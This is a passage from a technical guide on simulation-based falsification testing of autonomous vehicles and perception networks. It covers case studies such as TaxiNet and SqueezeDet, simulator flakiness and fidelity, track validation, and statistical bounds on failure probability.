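| 31 | 56 | −24.38 | Collision |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 | Safe |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 | Safe |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 | Safe |

The robustness value is the smallest distance to the obstacle, and it can be far below zero, presumably because the simulated car continues through the obstacle. At 25 mph, the error caused a collision from 40 metres but not from 45. At 24 mph, however, the car avoided an obstacle only 35 metres away, so a shorter distance was not always worse. Such results are hard to predict without the full simulation. When the team moved the obstacle sideways in the 27 mph case so that AlexNet recognised it, the car stayed at least 9.09 metres away. Another network, Inception-v3,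 missed a car 4.9 metres ahead, but this made no difference because the radar covered that distance.

The method can miss dangerous situations, because perception that is always wrong is not necessarily the most dangerous kind. With an 8-second gap in the oncoming traffic, the car turning left crosses safely whether it always sees the next oncoming car or never sees it. But if the network detects that car in some pictures and misses it in others, the turning car may hesitate and stop in the oncoming lane. The search would skip this situation because it counts as safe under both extreme assumptions.

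In a second experiment, the team did not use the two extreme assumptions and instead trained a small network to recognise cows on the road in a driving simulator. The network classified 95% of the validation images correctly, but the team found a cluster of errors by sampling the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the image. Most of the misclassified images they tried in the simulator led to a collision.

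### Car detection in a video game

In a study first published in 2019, Fremont and colleagues used Scenic to test the car-detection network SqueezeDet on its own, without connecting it to a driving system. SqueezeDet draws a box around each car it detects in an image from Grand Theft Auto V. Precision is the share of boxes that match an actual car, and recall is the share of actual cars that get a matching box. Because SqueezeDet is old, the comparisons are more interesting than the absolute scores.

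The team trained the network on 4,000 images, 1,000 each from Scenic programs with one, two, three and four cars. On 200 new images from the same programs, precision was 83.1% and recall was 92.6%. At noon in sunshine, precision was 85.7% and recall was 94.3%. At midnight in rain, precision fell to 72.8% while recall was 92.8%. The network still found nearly all the cars, but a larger share of its boxes were wrong. Counting only missed cars would not have revealed any effect of the bad weather.

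Another experiment concerned cars that partly hide each other. The baseline training set was 5,000 images from an existing dataset, collected while the game's own software drove around. The team then replaced 250 of these images (5%) with Scenic images of overlapping cars and trained the network again. The table gives averages over eight training runs.

| Training images | Test images | Precision | Recall |
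|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Original dataset | 72.9% | 37.1% |
| Original dataset | Overlapping cars | 62.8% | 65.7% |
| 5% replaced | Original dataset | 73.1% | 37.0% |
| 5% replaced | Overlapping cars | 68.9% | 67.3% |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by 6 points, and the scores on the original dataset hardly changed. The results for overlapping cars varied by several points between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

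The last experiment started from a single failure, in which the network reported three cars in an image of one car seen from behind at a slight angle. To find the cause, the team wrote Scenic programs that each varied part of the scene and kept the rest fixed, and generated 150 images from each program. With a different background, precision was still only 50.5%, so the background was not the cause. With different car models and colours, precision rose to 80.3%. Further rounds suggested that the viewing angle and the car's closeness to the camera were responsible, and that the car's model made little difference when the car was close.

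The team then replaced 10% of the training images in three different ways and compared the retrained networks with the original on 400 general images:

| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Cars close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

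Training on copies of the failed image made the network worse, probably because it overfit to that image. Training on images that matched the broadest description of the failure, any car close to the camera, helped most, although recall fell by about a point.

### Finding, explaining and repairing faults in TaxiNet

The fullest example of this process is a test of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a plane along a runway. A neural network estimates how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, using images from a camera on the right wing, and a conventional controller does the steering. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*, tested it in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so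 they could not guess the gaps in the training data in advance.

Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. In most tests the plane started up to 8 metres away from it, so the specification became

eventually[0,10] always (distance from centre line ≤ 1.5 m).

The plane had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres and then had to stay there until the 30-second run ended. The Scenic program varied six parameters: the plane's position along and across the runway, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day.

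Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them. TaxiNet met the specification in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%. VerifAI can analyse its table of results automatically, but with only six parameters the team could instead plot the robustness value against each one.

The plots showed poor results in the early morning, when the light was dim. They also showed the plane veering off the runway when it started 1,350 to 1,500 metres along. The airport map showed the cause, which was another runway that crosses at about 1,450 metres and interrupts the painted lines.

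At 8 a.m., TaxiNet did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 p.m. it did worse under the clear sky. Brightness could not explain this, since TaxiNet did very well at noon. The team noticed in the images that the plane's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon, and that clouds made the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow was the cause, they varied only the time of day and ran the simulations with and without shadows. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations in TaxiNet's performance disappeared.

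The team reran the counterexamples with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates to see which component was at fault. Every run met the specification, so the failures came from the network, not the controller. Compositional falsification uses the same perfect-perception step, but before the search.

The team then trained new versions of the network with the same number of images as the original:

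| Training images | Met specification | Left runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random samples from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton samples from the same program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The retrained networks performed consistently throughout the day. At the crossing, even the last version typically strayed several metres from the centre line. Fremont and colleagues point out that a 14% failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system, although TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

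### Whether retraining only moves the failures

The TaxiNet results partly support the idea that retraining on known failures only moves them elsewhere. The version retrained with extra images from the crossing did better there but worse than the other retrained versions over the rest of the runway. The training set stayed the same size, so each extra image of the crossing replaced one from elsewhere.

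Adding images instead of replacing them did not solve the problem. The team took the network that met the specification 82% of the time, added 20% more images, and continued training. The rate rose to 85% with general images from the Scenic program, stayed at 82% with images from the failures that a cross-entropy search had found, and fell to 73% with images of the crossing alone.

Most of TaxiNet's overall improvement came from training on varied images from the whole Scenic program, which raised its score from 55% to 82%. Emphasising the trouble spots known from counterexamples added only a few points. The test runs came from the same program, so the new networks had an advantage that the original may not have had. Their scores are weak evidence of how they would perform in conditions outside the program, such as at a different airport.

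But retraining doesn't always move failures elsewhere. It cut the total number of TaxiNet failures by more than two thirds, and training on images of overlapping cars improved SqueezeDet's precision on the hard cases without any measurable loss on the original dataset. The variety of the new images seems to matter a great deal, since close-up images of many different cars helped, whereas altered copies of one image did harm.

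Dreossi and colleagues recommend blind sampling for finding a varied set of failures and guided search for finding many similar ones. If training on a narrow set of failures causes overfitting, blind sampling is the safer source of training images. In the VerifAI toolkit, a user can pick training images at random from the error table, pick those most similar to each other, or generate new ones along the directions in which the failures vary most. Whichever images the engineers use, they need to test the new network on the whole scenario and run the search again, because testing on the old counterexamples only checks whether the old failures are gone.

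### End-to-end driving in reconstructed streets

TaxiNet's network passes two numbers to its controller, and a tester can replace those numbers with the true values. Many newer systems are end-to-end, meaning one network turns camera images into a planned path. They may have no separate perception output to replace, so compositional falsification is harder to apply.

Many teams now build three-dimensional simulator scenes from recorded drives, using *neural reconstruction*, instead of having artists model a town. A common technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the street as a huge number of soft, coloured blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until the view from each recorded camera position matches the recorded image. It can then render the street from nearby positions the car never occupied.

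The AlpaSim challenge of 2026 used such reconstructions to compare end-to-end driving models. According to KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), an account by one of the organisers, the tests were closed-loop, and the models had to fit into 16 GiB of graphics memory and aim to produce a new plan every tenth of a second. The organisers tested them on a fixed set of thousands of private scenes from ten countries and did not search for harder variations.

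*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that came third. The team adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, by first training it on human driving and then letting it drive in reconstructed streets. Wherever it drifted off course, a program with access to the map supplied a path back for it to learn. This resembles retraining on counterexamples, except that the team kept only situations from before a failure. The table counts failed scenes out of 433, and the final model's counts are averages over three training runs.

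| Failure | After human driving data only | After training in reconstructed streets |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road or the route | 56 | 16 |
| At-fault front collision | 15 | 15 |
| Other | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 91 | 35 |

The sideways failures did not turn into front collisions, which is further evidence against the sceptic's objection. But front collisions did not fall either, because the training never taught the model to slow down. A hand-written rule that uses the model's estimate of the vehicle ahead prevented most front collisions, which rose to 76 without it. The team used these 433 scenes to choose its methods, so the results may look slightly better than they would on new scenes.

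In the tests by Gao and colleagues, the other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car under test did. In 31 of the 35 front collisions where the team could compare the model's timing with the human driver's, the model was ahead, typically by two seconds, so it met traffic that the human had let pass. A car that stops correctly and then starts late can also be hit from behind by a replayed car that would have braked in reality, so such a collision is weak evidence of a fault in the driving model.

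### What a tester can change in a reconstruction

A falsifier searches by varying parameters, and a reconstructed scene has fewer to vary than an artificial town. *NeuRAD*, an earlier reconstruction method by Tonderski, Lindström and colleagues (2024), could already move the ego vehicle and move, add or remove other road users. NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, written with the carmaker Li Auto, describes what current tools can do and where they perform poorly.

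| Change | Possible? | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Drive a different path | Yes | Images get worse away from the recorded path |
| Move or remove a recorded road user | Yes | Blurred or missing parts that the cameras never saw |
| Insert a new road user | Yes | Wrong colours and no shadow |
| Use a different camera | Yes | Differences in lens and image processing |
| Use a different lidar | No | Only the recorded sensor works |
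| Change the sun or the weather | Not directly | The recording fixes the light |

Shifting the viewpoint three metres to the side, less than the width of many lanes, can visibly degrade the rendered road surface unless the software corrects for it. Traffic lights and brake lights can also blur or stay in one state, because basic Gaussian splatting assumes that colours do not change over time. Missing shadows can affect the search as well. TaxiNet's afternoon failures came from a shadow, so a search that inserted vehicles without shadows could miss a similar fault or find one that exists only in the simulator.

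NVIDIA's Harmonizer, a generative model, adds shadows and removes visible damage, but NVIDIA reports that it usually lowers measured image quality and the performance of perception software unless engineers first adapt it to the cameras in use. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) says that the organisers would switch Harmonizer off for the initial runs and on for the final runs of one of the two tracks. The organisers also had to correct their scoring, because in some scenes even a car that followed the recorded path exactly could receive a violation. A falsifier would have reported such scenes as counterexamples.

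Some simulators generate images instead of reconstructing them. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a video model that starts from one real image and a map of lanes and road users, then generates each subsequent image as the car drives. A text prompt can change the weather, lighting or time of day. Close to the recorded path, the generated videos were about as realistic as those from NVIDIA's reconstruction tool. Farther away, the reconstructions deteriorated sharply, while the generated videos deteriorated much less. The study's comparison of driving models counted only incidents within 4 metres of the recorded path, where reconstruction works best. Generating video takes much more computing than reconstruction, so a search can run fewer tests.

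The emergency brake's glare failure would be hard to find with either a reconstruction or a video model. A reconstruction includes the glare only if somebody recorded that street with the sun 8 to 11 degrees high and almost straight ahead. A video model can add a low sun from a text prompt, but a search can't use the phrase "low sun" to raise the sun one degree at a time. In an artificial town such as CARLA's, the tester can set the sun's elevation directly, although the rendered glare may differ from what a real camera would record.

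## Whether simulated results hold on the road

If a simulator does not model glare, the invented emergency brake passes every run. Its pass at 15 m/s with a low sun ahead and the pedestrian 30 metres away is a *false pass*, because the real car would crash. A simulator can also produce a *false failure*. If a poor tyre model makes the simulated car slow at 4.5 m/s² instead of 7, the car needs 32.5 metres to stop from 15 m/s without glare and hits a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, whereas the real car would stop in time.

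False passes are usually more dangerous than false failures, because engineers investigate failures but not passes. A false failure mostly wastes their time, although "repairing" it could do harm, for example by making the brake so sensitive that it stops the car for no reason in real traffic. Guided search makes both problems worse because it looks for low scores, including those caused by simulator errors, and avoids areas where simulator errors make the scores high.

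The verdict on a concrete scenario can change when the same simulator runs it again, when a different simulator runs it, or when a real car drives it.

### Repeating a test in one simulator

Software engineers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) looked for flaky tests in CARLA and in BeamNG, another detailed driving simulator. They ran each randomly generated test ten times, with fixed random seeds where the simulators allowed it. They used 100 tests for TransFuser, which was slow to run, and 1,000 for each of the other set-ups. The table shows the share of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others.

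| Requirement | CARLA, built-in driver | CARLA, Pylot | CARLA, TransFuser | BeamNG, built-in driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 6% | 1% | 40% | 67% |
| Keep away from other vehicles | 7% | 6% | 4% | 74% |
| Keep away from fixed objects | 16% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Reach the destination | 4% | 0% | 0% | 23% |

Traffic and scenery seem to greatly affect how often tests are flaky. In another set-up, BeamNG's built-in driver was alone on a single-lane road, and only 1% of the lane-keeping tests were flaky, compared with 67% in a small town with other vehicles.

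The BeamNG figures in the table are probably too high, though. The team counted 744 tests as flaky, which is also the number that broke the rule about other vehicles at least once in ten runs. If all 744 had also passed at least once, running each test once should produce at most about 670 failures, but a search that ran 1,000 tests once each found 712. Presumably some of the 744 failed every time and so were not flaky.

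Repeated runs of the same test can produce different scores even when the verdict stays the same. Amini and colleagues measure this variation as the difference between a test's highest and lowest scores. In 12 of the 17 combinations of set-up and requirement, at least one test's scores spanned the whole range observed in that set-up. A guided search that compares two such tests after running each once may keep the wrong one.

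Two team members watched videos of 40 tests whose scores varied between runs. In one test, the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. In 11 others, a vehicle lost control in some runs, for example by spinning on the spot. All runs of the remaining 28 tests looked like normal driving, so discarding absurd runs would not eliminate the variation. In one test with Pylot, the car hit a bicycle in one run and avoided it in another.

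In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, a later version of TransFuser. In 40 of them (31%), the number of safety violations differed between runs. This measure is broader than a changed verdict because it also counts scenarios that failed every time but with different numbers of collisions. At one four-way stop, the car sometimes crossed safely, sometimes got stuck facing another car, and sometimes hit it. In another scenario, a bug let the car drive through a street barrier on every run, and CARLA recorded between zero and five collisions per run.

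Both teams ruled out the neural networks as the source, since a trained network gives the same output for the same input. They suspect small timing differences between the simulator and the driving software. CARLA and BeamNG also add random noise to camera images. Osikowicz and colleagues note that computers round their results, so summing the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A difference of a few centimetres may then decide which car enters a junction first.

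The same team found no variation in 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, once they reset it properly before each run. But a repeatable simulator can still be wrong. The MetaDrive scenarios contained no pedestrians or cyclists, so they could not have revealed a failure to brake for one.

### What repeated runs can fix

If a concrete scenario ends in a collision in 30% of its runs, ten runs have a 97% chance of including at least one collision. Repeated runs can also be used to estimate how often the failure happens, which is more informative than a single pass-or-fail result.

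Discarding flaky tests, as some researchers do, can hide real dangers. A collision in three runs out of ten may still be a real failure, because conditions on a real road vary too. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) distinguishes randomness in the algorithm under test from variation in the infrastructure that runs it. A real car would also have the first kind, but the second may exist only on the tester's computers.

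Repeating tests leaves less computing time for new ones. With Pylot, Amini and colleagues found 66 tests that broke the rule about other vehicles when they ran 1,000 tests ten times each, and 19 when they ran 1,000 tests once each. Single runs therefore found nearly three times as many failing tests per simulation. A tester who wants to find failures should usually run each new test once and repeat only the failures and near misses.

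The team also trained classifiers to predict whether a test's score would vary, and repeated a test only while the classifier predicted that it would. This took between 3,600 and 4,400 simulations instead of 10,000. It found lower scores than running each test once, but not as low as running each test ten times. A classifier trained on one combination of simulator and driving system may not work on another, so the team trained a new one for each.

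Before starting a large experiment, Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 random scenarios ten times each to see how much the results vary. At five minutes a run, this takes at least 25 hours.

### Running the test in a second simulator

Detailed simulators are slow, so testers often search in a simpler one. Sorokin and colleagues measured how much this can mislead them by running 592 concrete scenarios in both a low-fidelity and a high-fidelity simulator. For the driving system Autoware Mini, the high-fidelity simulator was CARLA, with simulated lidar and detailed physics. The low-fidelity simulator gave the driving system the true positions of obstacles and used a bicycle model for the car's motion. For FrenetiX, a motion planner, the high-fidelity simulator was BeamNG and the low-fidelity one was CommonRoad, which is two-dimensional. The simpler simulators were 1.8 to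 4 times faster.

The team reports that the two simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result on 78.5% of the Autoware scenarios and 62.3% of the FrenetiX ones. Nearly all the matching results were passes. The low-fidelity simulator reproduced only 11.3% of the high-fidelity failures for one system and 25.4% for the other.

Sorokin and colleagues assign the 11.3% to Autoware, but their percentages add up only if it belongs to the system with the 62.3% agreement rate, so they probably swapped the two systems somewhere. The table below gives the breakdown their percentages imply, without naming the systems.

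| Outcome | Pair with 62.3% agreement | Pair with 78.5% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pass in both | 61% | 77% |
| Failure in both | 2% | 2% |
| Failure only in high fidelity | 13% | 5% |
| Failure only in low fidelity | 24% | 17% |

By this breakdown, false failures in the low-fidelity simulator outnumber false passes, although the team states the opposite. Two simulators that failed scenarios at these rates independently would still agree by chance on about 67% of scenarios in the first case and 77% in the second. The low-fidelity result was therefore almost no help in predicting the high-fidelity one, at least in this sample, which came partly from searches for failures.

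### Learning which simulator to use

The simulators may still agree reliably in some parts of the parameter space. To find those parts, SimFusion, the team's tool, trains a classifier on the scenarios that have run in both simulators. The classifier uses a scenario's parameters to predict whether the verdicts will match. A genetic algorithm then proposes new concrete scenarios. SimFusion runs each one in the low-fidelity simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the high-fidelity simulator otherwise.

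The team ran six searches for each method and scenario, and checked all low-fidelity failures in the high-fidelity simulator. The table gives the average number of confirmed failures per search and the average number of tests.

| Scenario | Low fidelity only | High fidelity only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 17 of 663 | 76 of 360 | 247 of 410 |
| Another car cuts in | 0 of 613 | 129 of 320 | 177 of 305 |
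| Highway lane change | 6 of 273 | 16 of 70 | 44 of 118 |

Overall, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the high-fidelity search. Speed does not explain most of this gain. In the cut-in scenario, SimFusion found more failures despite running slightly fewer tests.

Most of SimFusion's improvement seems to come from mixing simulators rather than from the classifier. When the team replaced the classifier with a random choice between the two simulators, SimFusion outperformed this version by only 17% for Autoware and 22% for FrenetiX. Mixing may help because the simulators' scores vary differently across the parameter space, so a search that stalls in one can make progress in the other.

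The comparison also slightly favors SimFusion because the time limit excluded the final checks in the high-fidelity simulator. Collecting the paired training runs for Autoware took another 7.4 hours. When the team spread this time over six searches, the average time per confirmed failure rose from 44 to 62 seconds.

SimFusion still missed some failures. When the team reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in low fidelity, 20% of the emergency braking scenarios and 16% of the highway scenarios failed in high fidelity. A threshold above 0.8 would catch more of these failures but send more scenarios to the slow simulator.

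In this study, a failure counts as "confirmed" if it also occurs in CARLA or BeamNG. These serve as the reference because they are more detailed, but they are still simulators, and their results can vary from run to run.

### When two detailed simulators disagree

Other researchers combine simulators of similar quality. Sorokin and colleagues cite work by Borg and colleagues, who repeated driver-assistance tests in two industrial simulators and concluded that relying on a single simulator is unreliable because some failures came from the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes digital siblings, an approach that generates tests separately in two simulators and then combines the results. The rationale is that a verdict is probably more reliable when both simulators agree on it.

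Comparing results from two independently built simulators works better for confirming failures than passes. If both produce a collision, a bug in one of them is an unlikely explanation. But if neither models glare, the emergency brake will pass low-sun tests in both, even if glare would make it fail on the road.

Counting only failures that occur in both simulators also increases the number of false passes. In the SimFusion data, this rule would discard nearly nine in ten high-fidelity failures for one pair of simulators and three in four for the other. If missing a danger is worse than checking a false alarm, the tester should investigate any failure in either simulator.

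### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues compared simulated results with those of a real car. They used a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, driving software from January 2019, at the GoMentum Station test site in California. The team first scanned part of the site with lidar and cameras and built a copy of it in the LGSVL simulator.

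In their Scenic program, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road at 1 m/s, stops partway and then walks on. The program had three parameters:

- the delay before the pedestrian starts, from 7 to 15 seconds
- the distance walked before stopping, from 4 to 7 metres
- the length of the pause, from 1 to 3 seconds

The specification required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre.

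VerifAI ran 1,294 simulations, and about 2% of them broke the rule. No simple pattern linked the parameters to the failures. Most failures formed one cluster, but others occurred at long starting delays, which the track equipment could not easily reproduce. The team chose two unsafe tests, three "marginal" tests that passed but were close to failures in the parameter space, and two safe tests surrounded only by passes.

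On the track, a motor pulled a platform carrying a pedestrian dummy across the road. The equipment could not start the dummy automatically, so someone started it by hand when a timer ran out. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day to do about 25 runs.

| Test | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distances on the track (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 | 2.06 (collision), 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 |
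| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 |

On the track, the car broke the rule in five of the eight runs of tests that were unsafe in simulation, and in one of the 15 runs of the other tests. If the simulated results were unrelated to the track results, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The simulator was therefore useful for deciding what to test with the real car.

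The rates are very uncertain. For the unsafe tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 86%. For the others, the share of safe runs could be from about 70% to 99%. Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat every run as independent, and the eight unsafe runs were repeats of only two tests.

Marginal 3 was the only false pass. Its closest distance in simulation was 5.85 metres, larger than in one of the two "safe" tests, but on the track the car once came within 1.94 metres of the dummy. Its robustness value did not indicate this risk, so a tester who chose track tests only by that value would have overlooked it. The failures near it in the parameter space did indicate the risk.

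### Why the real car failed

Fremont and colleagues replayed the car's logs to find the probable cause of each unsafe run. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second. The car braked at first but kept inching forward while the dummy paused, and hit it. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the remaining four, its planner switched back and forth between letting the pedestrian cross and going first. Five of the six failures therefore probably came from errors in prediction or planning, which a simulator can reproduce even if its images are imperfect.

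To compare the movements in detail, the team took four track runs with good GPS records, worked out the parameter values the equipment had actually produced, and simulated each run five more times. They measured the gap between two trajectories with the Skorokhod distance, which reflects the worst mismatch in position or timing. Two trajectories that match except for a 1-metre difference at one point have a distance of 1, and so do two trajectories that are identical except that one runs a second later.

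The average distance between the real trajectory and its simulations ranged from 5.1 to 10.9, compared with 1.1 to 3.7 among the five simulations of the same run. Repeated simulations varied considerably, but the real car differed from them much more. A second measure, which averages the mismatch over the whole trajectory, ranged from 0.9 to 1.4 between the real and simulated trajectories and from 0.2 to 0.4 among the simulations. The trajectories were similar most of the time but deviated widely at some points.

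Because of those deviations, a tester cannot use the simulated results to guarantee safety on the track. If the real car always stayed within 1 metre of the simulated one, a simulated distance above 3.5 metres would ensure the required 2.5 metres in reality (ignoring differences in timing). If the real car can deviate by 5 metres, the simulated distance has to exceed 7.5 metres, but it stayed below 6 metres in all seven tests.

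The team suggests several reasons for the gap. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. Apollo would not start from the exact position recorded on the track, so the team moved the car slightly. The simulated lidar may have returned fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on different computers in the two settings. LGSVL was deterministic, so the differences among repeated simulations must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

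Fremont and colleagues propose using this variation to choose track tests. A test that gives nearly the same result in every simulation is more likely to behave the same way on the track. A test whose results vary widely may be harder to reproduce, but it could also expose driving software that is too sensitive to small changes.

Track testing is much better at exposing false failures than false passes. Running each of the roughly 26 failures in this study once on the track would take about half a day, after setup. Running the nearly 1,270 passes would take about 50 times as long. If 2% of those passes were false, the search would have missed about 25 dangerous situations, about as many as it found. The track results can't be used to estimate the actual rate of false passes, because ten of the 15 runs came from tests that the team had picked for being close to failures.

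### Qualifying a virtual test environment

In October 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, a specification for judging whether a virtual test environment is good enough to evaluate automated driving systems. It sets criteria and procedures for both closed-loop and open-loop testing. (In open-loop testing, the system's decisions do not affect what it receives next, as when a tester plays recorded images to a perception network.)

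Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists three levels of qualification: how well the environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it, so good performance alone is not enough. A comparison like the one at GoMentum could be evidence of a simulator's performance for a car turning across a pedestrian's path in dry weather, but it would be weak evidence for using the same simulator to test motorway driving in rain.

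In its summary of an earlier draft, ISO gave examples ranging from software-only tests to "vehicle-in-the-loop" tests, which combine a real vehicle with simulated elements. The specification is intended for developers, test organisations and regulators. It can support the evidence that manufacturers submit for type approval, but it does not replace the regulations' requirements.

The specification's published scope excludes assessing individual simulation models, such as those of sensors or vehicle motion, and assessing the performance of the driving system. For the emergency brake, the tester would still have to validate the glare model separately, for example by comparing rendered images with photographs taken under a low sun. The specification may also need to be updated to cover newer simulators. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, which develops automated driving software and contributed to the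 specification, told Highways News that he looks forward to it covering the latest advances in simulation methods.

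## What a search that finds no failure shows

Suppose a tester runs the emergency brake 1,000 times in simulation and the car always stops in time. The tester can conclude that the brake is safe only if the search can find the failures, the parameters include their causes, the specification is correct, the simulator is accurate, and the system has not changed since the test.

If any of these is missing, an unsafe brake can pass. A grid can miss the glare window, a program can fix the sun at its midday height, and a simulator can omit glare. A monitor that reports a violation only when the logged gap to the pedestrian drops below zero will never report one. If a software update lengthens the normal delay from 0.5 to 1 second, the fastest car hits the nearest pedestrian even without glare (the margin is −1.1 metres), so the old results no longer apply to the updated car.

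A counterexample depends on fewer assumptions than a search that finds no failure. The specification and the simulator still have to be right, but how the search worked and which parameters the tester forgot don't matter.

### The bound after a clean random sample

If the runs are independent random draws from the scenario, a tester can say how much a clean record proves. A system that fails in a share p of concrete scenarios passes n random runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% gives

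(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Any system that fails more often than 3/n had less than a 5% chance of producing a clean record. The tester can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 3/n. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 99.9% it becomes 6.9.

After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.3%. The emergency brake actually fails in about 0.017% of random runs, so the bound is correct but about 17 times the true value. The brake would pass all 1,000 random runs 84% of the time, even though it hits pedestrians in glare.

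The 95% means that the method gives a bound that is too low at most 5% of the time, whichever system the tester applies it to. The probability that this particular car fails less than 0.3% of the time may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

Low bounds on the failure probability take a lot of computing. To show that a system fails at most once in a million runs, a tester needs 3 million runs without a failure. At 30 seconds each, that takes almost three years on one simulator, or about ten days on 100. The system must also be much safer than the bound requires, because it has a 90% chance of completing those runs without a failure only if its true failure probability is about 1/28 of the bound.

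If some runs fail, the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard formula from 1934, replaces 3/n. One failure in 1,000 runs gives a bound of 0.47%.

The tester must set the number of runs in advance and can't simply start again after a failure. Suppose a system fails in 0.3% of runs, and after each failed batch of 1,000 the engineers make a repair that has no effect. Each batch has a 5% chance of being free of failures, so the chance of at least one such batch in fourteen is 51%. Reporting only that batch would be misleading, because the system's failure rate is still 0.3%.

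### Why guided runs do not support this bound

The derivation assumes that every run has the same chance p of failing, and guided search deliberately breaks that assumption. For example, suppose a fault switches the emergency brake off below 10.05 m/s and the scenario has no glare. A guided search that makes 30 random runs and then 970 with fast cars misses this fault 74% of the time. In those cases, the tester sees 1,000 clean runs and claims with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.3%, when the true value is 1%.

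Only the 30 random runs support an upper bound on the failure probability, which is about 9.5%. Halton points can't be used for this because the sequence fixes them in advance. A tester who wants both a search for failures and a bound can set aside a fixed number of random runs and calculate the bound from those alone.

A clean guided search is more reassuring than a clean random one about failures that the score leads towards. But the tester can't say how much more reassuring without knowing how the score behaves near failures that nobody has found. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), who include two of VerifAI's creators, say in *ScenicProver* that falsification with such tools is useful for finding counterexamples but gives no probabilistic guarantee.

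### Importance sampling

A tester can concentrate on dangerous situations and still get a valid estimate by correcting for the concentration. This technique is importance sampling. Each failure counts with a weight:

weight = probability density under the scenario ÷ probability density under the search

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of all failing runs, divided by the total number of runs.

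For the emergency brake, suppose the tester puts the sun in the glare window in half the runs instead of 0.25% of them, and draws speed and distance as before. Glare now occurs 200 times as often as before, so each failure in glare counts as 1/200 of a failure. Of 1,000 runs, about 500 have glare and about 35 of those fail. The estimated failure rate is 35 ÷ 200 ÷ 1,000, or 0.0175%, with a standard error of about a sixth of that. Plain random sampling would need roughly 200,000 runs to be as precise.

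The tester in this example already knew about the glare. When the search has to discover where failures are, the weighted estimate may not reveal the ones it missed. Suppose the search draws speeds below 10.05 m/s once in 10,000 runs instead of once in 100. A sample of 1,000 runs then has a 90% chance of containing no such speed, and the estimate leaves out the low-speed fault. If one turns up, it counts as 100 failures and raises the estimate by 10 percentage points. The estimates are right on average, but nearly every one is badly wrong. A common precaution is to draw a tenth of the runs from the original distribution, so that no failure counts as more than ten.

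Some search algorithms can't supply the weights. With a genetic algorithm, for example, it is hard to calculate the probability that crossover and mutation would produce a particular test. A cross-entropy sampler doesn't have this problem, because it draws each batch from a known distribution.

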